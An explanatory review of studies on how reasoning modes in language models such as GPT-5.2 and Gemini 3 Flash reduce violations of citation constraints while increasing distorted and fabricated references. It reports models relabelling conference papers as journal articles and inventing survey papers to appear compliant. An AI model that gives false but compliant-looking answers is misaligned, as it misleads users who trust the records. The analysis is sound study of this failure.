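# The compliance-truthfulness trade-off in language models: how reasoning can replace constraint violations with distorted facts

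## Output constraints, closed-book recall and reasoning modes

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Users' requests often include an *output constraint*, a requirement on what the answer may contain or what form it must take, such as "Cite journal articles only". A model can fail by ignoring the constraint or by meeting it with false content. The *compliance-truthfulness trade-off* is the pattern in which better adherence to a constraint comes with more false content.

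Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked two commercial models for peer-reviewed journal articles. One answer listed *Autoformer*, a 2021 paper by Wu, Xu and colleagues that describes a neural network for long-range forecasting of, for example, energy use and weather. The model gave the right title, authors and year, but placed the paper in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, volume 35, issue 10, pages 1 to 15. That journal is real, but it never published *Autoformer*, and the model made up the volume, issue and page numbers. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in volume 34 of its proceedings, pages 22419 to 22430.

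### Five ways to respond

Suppose the request is for journal articles on time-series transformers, one of Niimi's topics. (A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models; researchers also use it to forecast sequences of measurements.)

*Real compliance* would mean giving a true record that meets the constraint, and at least one exists. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for interpretable multi-horizon time series forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2021) appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, volume 37, issue 4, pages 1748 to 1764.

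A *constraint violation* is an output that breaks the stated requirement. For example, one of Niimi's models cited the paper on Informer, another forecasting network, and correctly placed it in the proceedings of the AAAI conference. Every detail was right, but the answer broke the requirement because it was a conference paper.

*Distortion* means altering the details of a real item so that it appears to meet the constraint, as happened with Autoformer. *Fabrication* means inventing an item that does not exist. On the topic of knowledge distillation, a reasoning model in the same test invented a paper called "Privacy-preserving knowledge distillation: A review and outlook", credited it to Zhang, Wang and Liu, and gave it a volume and page range in the journal *IEEE Access*.

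*Abstention* means declining to answer, or stating that the request cannot be met. It can be partial, as when a model returns the three articles it can recall and stops. *Padding to k* (2026), a study of extraction lists with a minimum length, counts an admission that the list is short as abstention. An abstention can also be false. "I can recall only three" does not mean "only three exist", and a model that denied the existence of any journal article on the topic would be wrong, given the article by Lim and colleagues. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of unanswerable questions, makes a similar distinction by scoring an admission of missing knowledge as correct abstention and putting a denial of the question's premise in a separate class.

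Real outputs are not always easy to classify. Niimi also reports a record for "Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks" with the wrong year, volume and issue and a missing author. The journal was correct, so these errors did not help the record satisfy the journals-only rule and are ordinary faulty recall. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in NeurIPS 2025 papers. One of them cites a real ICLR 2024 paper as an EMNLP 2023 paper, with two authors dropped and one added. It looks just like the Autoformer record, but whether it counts as distortion in the present sense depends on what somebody asked the model for, which we can't tell from the citation alone.

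A model can also warn that a task might be impossible and then attempt it anyway. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) found that some models did this when given programming requests that nobody could satisfy. The study counts this "hedged compliance" as hallucination, which seems right when the user may copy the code and skip the warning.

### Parametric memory and the closed-book setting

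A model's *parametric memory* consists of whatever facts it retains from training, stored in its billions of numerical weights. This memory has no index and does not record where each fact came from. In a *closed-book setting*, the model must rely on this memory alone, without search, retrieval or other tools.

The term "closed-book" compares the model to a student who has to memorise everything before an exam. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) further trained T5, a model that had learned to fill in missing stretches of text, to answer questions with no accompanying document. Larger versions did better, and the best one matched the reference answer on about 62% of the test questions in TriviaQA, a collection from quiz leagues. The researchers also noted that the model gave no indication of where an answer came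 from, and produced realistic-looking answers when it was unsure.

Parametric recall has improved since. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual answers from memory, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The higher score still leaves more than a quarter of the questions without a correct answer. The usual alternative is to fetch documents from an external collection and give them to the model with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) calls such a collection non-parametric memory and notes that people can inspect and revise it directly. A model with a bibliographic database could look up Autoformer, which Niimi's models could not do.

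### Reasoning modes and self-verification

A model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. If the model first writes notes on the problem, those notes influence the answer. A *reasoning mode* is a setting in which the model writes this intermediate text before answering, and the amount is often adjustable. Niimi ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its "reasoning effort" at none and at medium, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash with its "thinking level" at minimal and at high. Gemini's minimal setting makes reasoning less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the Gemini comparison is a slightly less exact test of answering with and without reasoning.

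A model may use its notes for *self-verification*, which means checking its own draft without outside evidence. For the Autoformer record, checking compliance is much easier than checking whether the stated journal is correct. The model can notice that a NeurIPS paper breaks a journals-only rule from the prompt, the draft, and the very common knowledge that NeurIPS is a conference. But to notice that *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* never published the paper, it needs the paper's publication history, and in a closed-book setting it can get that only from the memory that produced the draft.

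An early form of the trade-off appeared in *KITAB*, before built-in reasoning modes were common. Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for books by a given author that met a further condition, such as a range of publication years. When the prompt told the model to list all the author's books from memory and then filter the list, real books by the author that failed the condition fell from 24% to 19% of the output, while titles not by the author rose from 26% to 33%. The second figure includes both invented books and real books by other people, so it doesn't show how much was fabrication and how much was misattribution. Both changes are small, and the baseline prompt also asked for a short justification of each title, so the comparison is between more and less intermediate text.

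### Format, content and bans on declining

Output constraints differ in what is needed to check them. A *format constraint* governs the form of the answer. Niimi's prompt required valid JSON, a notation that stores data as named fields. A short program can check that an answer is valid JSON without using any facts about publishing. *Constrained decoding* can guarantee valid JSON by blocking any token (a word or fragment of a word) that would break the format.

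A *content constraint*, such as "journal articles only", limits what an answer may be about or include. The Autoformer record passes every check a program could run on its form, because the journal field contains a journal name and the volume field contains a number. But the record violates the content constraint because the paper it describes is a conference paper, and only someone with access to the facts can tell.

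Other constraints are *bans on declining*. Niimi asked for ten records, forbade any additional explanation, and ended the prompt with the instruction "All fields must be filled in." Together, these instructions left the model nowhere to say it was unsure except in a confidence score from 0 to 100, which the prompt requested with each record. The score let the model express doubt about an entry but not withhold it. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) isolates this kind of pressure by holding an unanswerable question fixed and varying the answer format: free prose, a form that includes an *escape value*, or a form without one. An escape value is an allowed entry, such as null or "insufficient evidence", that lets a model honestly leave a field unfilled.

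A truthful record can also break more than one constraint. Autoformer appeared in the NeurIPS proceedings, which have volume numbers but no issue numbers, so a truthful record for it would have broken two rules in Niimi's prompt, the one about journals and the one about filling every field. Informer appeared in the AAAI proceedings, which number both volumes and issues, so its truthful record could fill every field and break only the rule about journals.

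Abstaining can itself break a format constraint, which makes some compliance scores misleading because they count an objection the same as a failed attempt. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), one test required models to write without a certain letter. GPT-5.2 failed 493 times, but in 443 of those cases it had explained that the task was infeasible and used the forbidden letter in the explanation. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 288 times, once for this reason.

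### No true answer, or none that comes to mind

Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that have no true answer, including one to count the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory, which is mathematically impossible, and one to use a software package that nobody ever published. Across 17 openly available models, 54% of responses were ungrounded code and 31% were refusals. Larger models hallucinated less, but the improvement was uneven. From the smallest models to the largest, the hallucination rate fell from 84% to 32% on theoretical impossibilities and contradictory requirements, but only from 88% to 61% on things that do not exist. A model can find a contradiction by reasoning about the request, but reasoning alone cannot reveal that a plausible package name is missing from a registry.

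Abdin and colleagues put a number on how restrictive a constraint is. If *N* is the number of items in the domain, say all the books by an author, and *S* is the number that satisfy the constraint, then the *constrainedness* is

κ = 1 − *S*/*N*.

No true answer exists when κ equals 1, which was the case for about 8% of the single-condition queries. But κ is based on which books exist and doesn't account for whether the model can recall them. For example, an author may have two books that meet the condition, and the model may recall neither.

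Niimi describes the journals-only rule as one that the models' trained knowledge could not satisfy. That is too strong for any single record, because qualifying articles exist, such as the one on Temporal Fusion Transformers, and for some topics they are well known. But the models had to list ten *famous* journal articles on each topic, and Niimi chose the topics because conferences dominate them. The first few places on a list may therefore test recall, while a tenth famous article may not exist. Niimi doesn't count the qualifying articles per topic, so we can't tell where a list stops being hard to recall and becomes impossible to complete. This matters because an honest model has to abstain from an impossible request or offer an openly labelled substitute, but a better prompt or a search tool might still correct a poorly recalled answer.

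A model may fail to recall a fact because it never stored it, or because it stored it but fails to produce it. *HACK* (2025) asks each closed-book question six times and treats six failures as a sign that the knowledge is missing, which was the outcome for about 30% of TriviaQA questions. Six failures are weak evidence of this, because another wording might succeed. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, conclude that the strongest models encode nearly all the facts tested and that recall is the bottleneck.

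### Distortion among the hallucinations

Researchers call most false output from language models *hallucination*, but they disagree about what the word covers. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two types. *Factuality hallucination* conflicts with the real world or cannot be verified against it. *Faithfulness hallucination* departs from the user's instructions or the supplied text, or contradicts itself.

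Distortion falls on the factuality side. It most closely resembles the survey's *relation error*, a false link between real items, such as the claim that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb, which he only improved. Autoformer and *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* are both real, but Autoformer was not published there. The made-up page numbers are a smaller fabrication within the distortion. Wholly invented papers fall under the survey's *factual fabrication*, which it illustrates with the claim that the building of the Eiffel Tower drove a "Parisian tiger" to extinction.

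The truthful Informer record also counts as a hallucination, of the faithfulness type. The survey has a class for *instruction inconsistency*, and *HAD* (2025), a later taxonomy, explicitly includes failures to meet requirements on format, length, subject or tone. A model that stops listing conference papers and starts relabelling them has therefore replaced a faithfulness hallucination with a factuality one. A benchmark that added the two together could show no change, even though a reader could find the Informer paper from its record but would not find Autoformer in the IEEE journal.

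*Confabulation* has the least settled meaning of these terms. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the model's sampling. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the correct protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data were wrong, and from cases where it "lies" in pursuit of a reward. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word for nearly the opposite, an error that persists under every rewording of the question. If some equivalent wording produces the right answer, they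 call the error a *semantic illusion*. They do not count an admission of uncertainty as hallucination.

It is unclear whether the Autoformer record is a confabulation in either sense. Farquhar and colleagues would call it one if repeated runs named a different journal each time. If every run named the same IEEE journal, their definition would exclude it, and a detector that looks for disagreement between samples would miss it. Niimi collected only one list of ten per topic in each condition, which is too few to tell whether the journal would vary.

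## The journal-only experiment with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash

Niimi tested the common expectation that a reasoning mode makes a model more reliable. The test was closed-book and used topics where most of the well-known papers broke the journals-only rule. Niimi posted the paper as a preprint on 4 January 2026. The results cover two models from late 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* model page now lists GPT-5.2 as a previous frontier model.

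### The prompt and the settings

Niimi chose 25 topics from recent computer science. Some are new and narrow, such as speculative decoding (a way to make language models generate text faster) and low-rank adaptation (a way to retrain them with less computation). Others, such as reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimization, have decades of journal literature. For each topic, each model produced one list of ten records at each of two reasoning settings, giving 250 records in each of four conditions and 1,000 in all.

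The journals-only rule appears once in the prompt, in the request for "10 famous peer-reviewed journal articles" on the topic. The prompt does not mention conferences or preprints, so the models had to infer that neither would qualify. Niimi calls the instruction explicit, which is fair as far as the word "journal" goes, but a careless reader could mistake the proceedings of the biggest computer-science conferences for journals because they have volume numbers.

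Niimi also chose journals partly to keep the models from answering "I don't know". Journal articles normally have a volume, an issue number and a page range, so a model that lists them has no good reason to leave a field blank. In an earlier experiment, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for "academic papers" of any kind and let it leave a field empty if it was unsure. Similarly, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* advises developers extracting data from documents to have the model enter null for a missing field "rather than guessing". The 2026 prompt was deliberately harsher, so its error rates shouldn't be read as typical of everyday requests for references.

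Both comparisons keep the model the same and change only the reasoning setting, which is cleaner than comparing a reasoning model with a different model that doesn't reason. But the two companies' settings aren't equivalent. "Medium" is the third of five levels for GPT-5.2, while "high" is the top level for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 defaults to no reasoning, whereas Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* gives "high" as the default for Gemini 3 Flash. A developer who left the setting unchanged would therefore have used GPT-5.2 in its no-reasoning condition and Gemini in its full-reasoning one.

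Two reported details don't match OpenAI's documentation. Niimi reports a temperature of 1.0 for both models, a setting that controls how randomly they choose each token. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature only when reasoning effort is "none" and returns an error otherwise, so the runs at medium effort presumably used the default. Niimi also gives GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff as June 2025, while OpenAI gives 31 August. Neither discrepancy seems large enough to affect the results.

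### Annotation and the two scoring schemes

Twenty undergraduates checked about 50 records each. They searched Google Scholar for each title and wrote down the matching reference and its citation count, or "Not found". Niimi then validated the annotations by hand. This included looking for later peer-reviewed versions, because computer scientists often post a preprint before publishing a paper. The paper doesn't report how often two annotators agreed on the same record.

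Papers with two versions make the records harder to check. One of the 25 topics is generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images. Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" at NeurIPS in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. An annotator who found only the 2014 paper could mistake a correct record of the 2020 article for a relabelled conference paper. Niimi knew about this pair from the GPT-4.1 study and may well have caught such cases. But the distortion category holds only 12 to 32 records per condition, so even a few mistakes would matter.

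Niimi scored every record in two ways. The first scheme sorts errors into constraint violations, distortions and fabrications. A real journal article counts as none of these, even if its page numbers are wrong.

The second scheme comes from the GPT-4.1 study and does not apply the journals-only rule. It scores *authenticity* from 0 to 2. A real paper with accurate details scores 2, a real paper with some wrong details scores 1, and a record that matches no paper scores 0. The correct conference record for Informer therefore scores 2, although it is a violation under the first scheme. The relabelled Autoformer record scores 1, the same as a genuine journal article with one wrong page number.

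### Fewer violations, more distortions and inventions

The table gives the share of the 250 records in each class. The last row is 100% minus the shares for the three kinds of error, and does not appear in Niimi's paper.

| | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Distortion | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
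| Fabrication | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of the three | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

One entry corrects a misprint in Niimi's table of error rates, which gives GPT-5.2's fabrication rate without reasoning as 8.8%. The rate should be 8.0%, which matches both the 2.8-point difference from the medium setting in the same table and the 20 fabricated records out of 250 in the table of authenticity scores.

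Both models broke the rule much less often with reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 broke it in 187 of 250 records, of which 160 were conference papers and 27 were preprints. At medium reasoning effort, it broke the rule 33 times. Gemini's violations fell from 165 to 65.

Distortion rose by 6.0 points in both models, from 12 records to 27 in GPT-5.2 and from 17 to 32 in Gemini. The increase came almost entirely from conference papers that the models presented as journal articles. These rose from 7 to 23 in GPT-5.2 and from 11 to 25 in Gemini, while the number of relabelled preprints hardly changed.

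Fabrication rose from 20 records to 27 in GPT-5.2 and from 15 to 30 in Gemini. Niimi compared the conditions with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a split this uneven would be if the setting made no difference. The increase was significant for Gemini but not for GPT-5.2.

### Where the removed violations went

Niimi concludes that the reasoning models cut violations "through two problematic strategies", distortion and fabrication. Subtracting the percentages in the table gives a different result, which is not in the paper.

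| Change with reasoning, in percentage points | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | −61.6 | −40.0 |
| Distortion | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| Fabrication | +2.8 | +6.0 |
| None of the three | +52.8 | +28.0 |

Distortion and fabrication together account for 8.8 points of GPT-5.2's 61.6-point fall in violations and 12.0 points of Gemini's 40.0-point fall. The rest of the fall, 86% for GPT-5.2 and 70% for Gemini, is matched by an increase in records with none of the three errors. Most of these should be real journal articles, though some may have wrong details and a few could be textbooks, since Niimi counts only conference papers and preprints as violations.

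At medium effort, 166 of GPT-5.2's records were fully accurate. Even if all 33 violations were among them, at least 133 records were accurate and met the rule (leaving aside any textbooks). Without reasoning, at most 31 did both, because only 31 avoided all three errors. The share of GPT-5.2's records that did both therefore rose from at most 12% to at least 53%. For Gemini, the same calculation gives at most 53 such records without reasoning and at least 58 with it, so the improvement could be slight or much larger.

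The effect of the trade-off on readers depends on whether they can recognise conferences and preprints and discard those records. Readers who trust every record are worse off with reasoning, because distortions and fabrications together rose from 32 records to 54 in GPT-5.2 and from 32 to 62 in Gemini. Readers who discard conferences and preprints would keep 63 of GPT-5.2's records without reasoning, of which 32, about half, are distorted or invented. With reasoning, they would keep 217, of which 54, a quarter, are distorted or invented. For Gemini, the share falls from 38% to 34%. These figures assume that the invented records all named journals, but the distorted share still falls if fabrications are left out, from 28% to 14% in GPT-5.2 and from 24% to 21% in Gemini. For these readers, reasoning therefore makes GPT-5.2's apparently compliant records more trustworthy and leaves Gemini's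 about as trustworthy as before.

These are all net changes and don't track individual records. The models wrote a new list in each condition, and a conference paper from the first list may be missing from the second. Niimi's description of records as "converted" suggests a one-to-one exchange, which nobody has traced. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) gives some idea of how much lists can change without the journals-only rule. In that study, a later OpenAI model suggested 20 references for each of 1,000 papers, once at low effort and once at high. Only about 37% of the low-effort references appeared again in the high-effort list for the same paper, though some of that turnover would happen between any two runs.

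### Why authenticity rose for one model and fell for the other

The authenticity scores moved in opposite directions.

| Number of records | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (2) | 140 | 166 | 158 | 123 |
| Real, with errors (1) | 90 | 57 | 77 | 97 |
| Fabricated (0) | 20 | 27 | 15 | 30 |
| Mean score | 1.480 | 1.556 | 1.572 | 1.372 |

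Niimi explains the divergence by saying that GPT-5.2 kept more of its records accurate, while Gemini shifted "heavily toward distortion". The claim about GPT-5.2 is right, but the claim about Gemini doesn't fit the other table, in which distortions rose by 15 records in both models.

The models differ in ordinary errors, such as a wrong year or a missing author. A distorted record has at least one false detail, so it should score 1. Subtracting the distortions from the middle row therefore leaves the real papers with ordinary errors, which fell from 78 to 30 in GPT-5.2 but rose from 60 to 65 in Gemini. Fabrications, which lose two points each, also rose by 15 in Gemini and by 7 in GPT-5.2.

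Out of a possible 500 points across 250 records, GPT-5.2 lost 15 more to distortion and 14 more to fabrication, but 48 fewer to other errors. Its total rose by 19 points, which raised its mean by 0.076. Gemini lost 15 more points to distortion, 30 more to fabrication and 5 more to other errors. Its total fell by 50 points, which lowered its mean by 0.200.

GPT-5.2's average authenticity went up while its distortions more than doubled. The average doesn't show this increase because the scale scores a false journal name the same as a slip in a page number. GPT-5.2's gain is also small enough to be noise. If the 250 records were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.06, not much less than the gain. Gemini's fall is more than three standard errors. On this evidence, Gemini's average authenticity fell, while GPT-5.2's may not have changed.

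The data don't explain why GPT-5.2 made so many fewer ordinary errors. Reasoning may have helped it recall details more exactly, or it may have shifted towards journal articles it knew well.

### The invented survey papers

At the higher reasoning settings, the two models together invented 57 papers. Of these, 25 were surveys or reviews and 19 were attributed to IEEE journals. The invented review of privacy-preserving knowledge distillation in *IEEE Access* is in both groups.

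Niimi gives a sensible explanation of why such papers are easy to invent. *IEEE Access* is a mega-journal, which publishes a very large number of articles across many subfields, so a paper on almost any computing topic would seem to belong there. A plausible survey title needs little more than the topic's name and a phrase like "a comprehensive review". Niimi also describes the pattern as "strategically advantageous" for meeting the constraint.

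That last step is harder to support. Niimi does not break down the 35 papers that the models invented at the lower settings, so it isn't clear that reasoning had anything to do with the preference for surveys. Surveys in computer science also tend to appear in journals, while conferences mostly take new results, so any model that guesses at a journal article should guess "survey" fairly often. A case in the GPT-4.1 study points the same way. GPT-4.1 had no journals-only rule and no reasoning mode, but it credited Goodfellow and colleagues with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" in *Communications of the ACM*. The authors and the journal match a real article, but the second half of the title sounds like a survey and isn't in the title of either of their papers.

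### How accurate and how honest the violations were

Niimi says the models put accuracy before compliance when they run without reasoning, and calls their violations "honest". The first claim is too generous, because only 140 of GPT-5.2's 250 records (56%) and 158 of Gemini's (63%) were right in every detail.

Some of the violations were also inaccurate. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 produced 187 violations but only 140 accurate records of any kind, so at least 47 violations, or a quarter, contained a mistake. By the same subtraction, at least 7 of Gemini's 165 violations did too.

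The violations are "honest" only in a limited sense. A knowledgeable reader can see that a record naming the AAAI conference breaks the rule. But the models gave no notice that they were breaking it, and the ban on explanations did not allow them to give one. The conference name appeared in the "journal" field, usually with a volume number, so a student unfamiliar with the research area could have copied the entry into a bibliography as a journal article.

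Niimi collected the confidence scores but did not report them. They might have settled part of this question. A score of 30 out of 100 for the Autoformer record would have given the user some warning, while a score of 95 would have strengthened the charge that the model misled the user.

### How certain the increases are

Fisher's test treats the 250 records in a condition as independent, but they came in 25 lists, and entries in the same list are not independent. If a model counts conference proceedings as journals early in a list, it will probably break the rule several times in that list. Some topics also have far more journal articles than others.

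*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to handle grouped data like this with *clustered standard errors*, which account for how strongly outcomes within a group vary together. If the ten records in each list always had the same outcome as one another, each list would count as one observation, and the sample would shrink from 250 to 25. Using real test results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the correction multiplied standard errors by 1.1 on one test, 1.9 on another and 3 on a third.

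The fall in violations would still be clear after any of these corrections. Even if the standard errors were three times as large, Gemini's 40-point drop would be more than three standard errors from zero, and GPT-5.2's would be even more.

The increases in distortion are much less certain. Treating the records as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 10.7 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.8 to 11.2 for Gemini. If clustering made the standard errors a third larger, both intervals would include zero. But the same 25 topics appear in every condition, and Miller recommends comparing such data item by item, which usually narrows the interval because hard topics are hard in both conditions. Niimi does not report results by topic, so readers can't make this comparison.

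Niimi compared seven rates in each of two models, which makes 14 tests, so a few could fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.0036. Most of the violation results have p-values well below this, but the overall increases in distortion (p ≈ 0.02 for GPT-5.2 and 0.04 for Gemini) and Gemini's increase in fabrication (p ≈ 0.03) are no longer significant. This correction is stricter than necessary because some of the rates are sums of others.

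Distortions rose in both models, which is the best evidence that the increase is real. Across the two models, they went from 29 out of 500 records to 59. If the records were independent, chance would produce a gap that wide only about once in a thousand tries. They aren't fully independent, so chance is a more plausible explanation than that figure suggests, but it still seems unlikely. The evidence for an increase in fabrication is weaker, since the increase for GPT-5.2 is only seven records. Running each prompt several times would have reduced the noise.

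### The missing condition without a journal rule

Niimi's central claim is that reasoning leads to distortion because the model is trying to satisfy a constraint. The natural test has four conditions per model, with reasoning on or off and the journals-only rule present or absent. Niimi ran only the two with the rule, so the experiment cannot show whether reasoning would increase distortion just as much when any kind of paper was allowed. If it did, the constraint would not be the cause.

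Models certainly misplace papers without being told to list journals. In the GPT-4.1 study only 15 of 100 records were completely correct, while 68 described real papers with some wrong details and 17 matched nothing. One of the faulty records moved the paper on retrieval-augmented generation from NeurIPS to a journal, the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. Under the 2026 scheme that would count as a distortion. Another went the opposite way, taking "Switch Transformers" out of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and placing it at NeurIPS. A third moved an article from one journal to another. No single rule would push a model in all three directions. (The template in that study did have a field called "journal", which could have encouraged some of the errors.)

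*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of false citations from several models, points to the same kind of ordinary error. It classed 58.3% of the false citations as "probable real", 31% as near misses, and only 6.0% as outright fabrications. It attributes the errors to models recalling part of a reference and reconstructing the rest badly.

Some of the distortions in Niimi's data are therefore likely to be mistakes that happened to name a journal. This is most plausible for the 12 and 17 distortions at the lower reasoning settings. Such mistakes explain the increase less easily, because it was concentrated in conference papers presented as journal articles, as we would expect if the constraint caused it.

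Even so, the increase could come from biased guesses rather than from a model changing venues it knew. A model might remember a paper's title and authors but not where it appeared. If its notes include the requirement that the list contain journals, it will fill the gap with a journal, and the record will be just as false as if the model had altered a fact. Niimi argues that papers as highly cited as Autoformer must be in the models' memory in full, but the experiment doesn't test this separately.

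The all-fields rule is another possible cause. It was present in every condition, and on its own it favours venues with issue numbers, which NeurIPS lacks. An experiment that dropped the journals-only rule but kept the required fields could separate the effects of the two rules.

The study by Mobini and colleagues comes close to testing one of the missing conditions, reasoning without a constraint. They gave GPT-5.5 the title, authors, venue, year and abstract of a published paper and asked for 20 relevant references. The prompt did not restrict venues or specify a citation style, and the model had no search tools. A program then looked for each reference in four bibliographic databases and counted it as verified if its title and authors matched a record closely enough.

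High effort raised the share of verified references from 78.3% to 84.8% and lowered the share with no acceptable match from 12.4% to 6.8%. These unmatched references are the study's closest equivalent to Niimi's fabrications, although a missing match doesn't prove that a paper doesn't exist. The share of references with no detected bibliographic errors also rose, from 61.5% to 71.7%.

With no constraint, more reasoning roughly halved GPT-5.5's untraceable references. Under the journals-only rule, untraceable references rose slightly with more reasoning for GPT-5.2 and doubled for Gemini. We would expect this contrast if the constraint caused the damage, and it is the best outside support for Niimi's reading. The support is indirect because GPT-5.5 is a newer model, its lower setting still allowed some reasoning, and the abstract in its prompt gave it far more to go on than a two-word topic.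 The study also cannot measure distorted venues, because its matching ignored them and would have verified a record that moved Autoformer to an IEEE journal.

### Two vendors and the claim of a fundamental limitation

Because OpenAI's and Google's models moved in the same direction, Niimi concludes that the trade-off is "a fundamental limitation of reasoning" and that the agreement rules out explanations tied to one company's implementation. But agreement between two models shows little more than that the problem isn't peculiar to one of them. Both are closed commercial products, so outside researchers can't see whether their architectures differ in any way that matters here. Companies that build chat assistants may well train them in similar ways, which would produce the same agreement and which developers could in principle correct. In the limitations section, Niimi is more careful and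 calls for tests on other architectures.

The two models' results also agree only in part. With reasoning on, distortion rose equally in both, but Gemini still had twice as many violations as GPT-5.2 and added more fabrications. Gemini's accuracy also fell, while GPT-5.2's did not. These differences might come from the models themselves or from the reasoning settings, which were medium for one and high for the other and need not involve similar amounts of thinking.

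Other studies give reasons to expect models to differ. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, 37% of GPT-5-mini's false citations and 29% of GPT-5-nano's were "distant chimeras", loose composites inspired by real work, compared with 1% to 3% for nearly every other model. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, with instructions to cite sources for factual claims. Reasoning generally reduced hallucination, but additional effort did not reliably reduce it further, and reasoning made no meaningful difference for DeepSeek's models. Neither study used a journals-only rule, so they don't contradict Niimi's result, but they make it risky to predict from two models how a third would behave.

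Niimi describes models that recognise the constraint and then "actively distort" what they know. Niimi also did not examine the reasoning text in which such a step might appear, and lists this as a limitation of the study. Reading that text would be an obvious next step, but it might not settle whether models do this. Mobini and colleagues scored GPT-5.5's summaries of its reasoning for signs of caution and checking. These signs were more common at high effort, but within each effort level, the reference lists whose summaries described more checking did not consistently contain more verifiable references.

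## Date windows and other limits on citations

Niimi kept the journals-only rule in place and varied the reasoning setting. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (March 2026) instead added and removed rules without varying reasoning. They wrote 144 questions of the form "What evidence supports...", with 24 in each of six areas ranging from software engineering to the humanities. Four models answered every question from memory, writing a short academic text and a list of references each time.

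The baseline prompt asked for exactly five citations. A second prompt added a strict window of publication years. The survey prompt asked for a related-work section sorted into three or four approaches, with eight citations. The non-disclosure prompt told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, as a company might instruct a commercial writing assistant. The last prompt combined all three demands. The five prompts produced 2,880 answers with 17,443 citations.

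A program searched for each citation in the bibliographic databases Crossref and Semantic Scholar and classed it as existing, fabricated or unresolved. Unresolved citations only partly matched a real record, and a hand check of a sample suggested that the models had invented nearly half of them. The table gives the share the program verified as existing, with the fabricated share in brackets, and the rest are unresolved.

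| | Baseline | Date window | Survey | Non-disclosure | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% (15.7%) | 11.9% (34.7%) | 47.5% (16.1%) | 34.9% (16.5%) | 10.6% (35.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% (28.1%) | 1.9% (45.1%) | 20.3% (30.2%) | 17.5% (31.7%) | 0.5% (45.2%) |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% (44.2%) | 1.4% (45.5%) | 2.0% (54.7%) | 7.8% (41.0%) | 0.1% (50.7%) |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 6.8% (36.9%) | 1.1% (39.4%) | 3.8% (43.6%) | 4.5% (39.8%) | 0.8% (38.6%) |

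### Acceptable years on untraceable papers

The date window lowered the share of verified citations more than any other single constraint. Claude Sonnet's verified share fell by 26 points (95% confidence interval about 21 to 32), and only about 14 of GPT-4o's 720 citations were verified. The two smaller models already had low verified shares, but their declines were also larger than chance would explain. Zhao and colleagues resampled whole questions, so these intervals account for clustering, unlike Niimi's tests.

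Yet the models almost always followed the rule. With the window alone, at most 2.6% of any model's citations had a year outside it, though Claude Sonnet reached 2.7% under the combined prompt. The models averaged five citations per answer with or without the window.

The date window seems to have affected which titles the models wrote, as well as the years they put beside them. Putting false years on real papers, a distortion much like Autoformer's move to an IEEE journal, doesn't seem to have been the main change. Under the study's scoring, a real title with a false year can't count as fabricated if a database holds the paper, and a year that is wrong by more than one would usually make the citation unresolved. But most of the loss went to the fabricated class, which grew by 19 points for Claude Sonnet and 17 for GPT-4o, while the unresolved class grew by only 7 and 5. These are net changes,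 so some re-dating could have happened without showing up in them.

Models can therefore give compliant but false answers without reasoning. GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 have no built-in reasoning mode, and Zhao and colleagues did not vary reasoning for Claude Sonnet. By contrast, GPT-5.2 without reasoning broke the journals-only rule in about three-quarters of its records.

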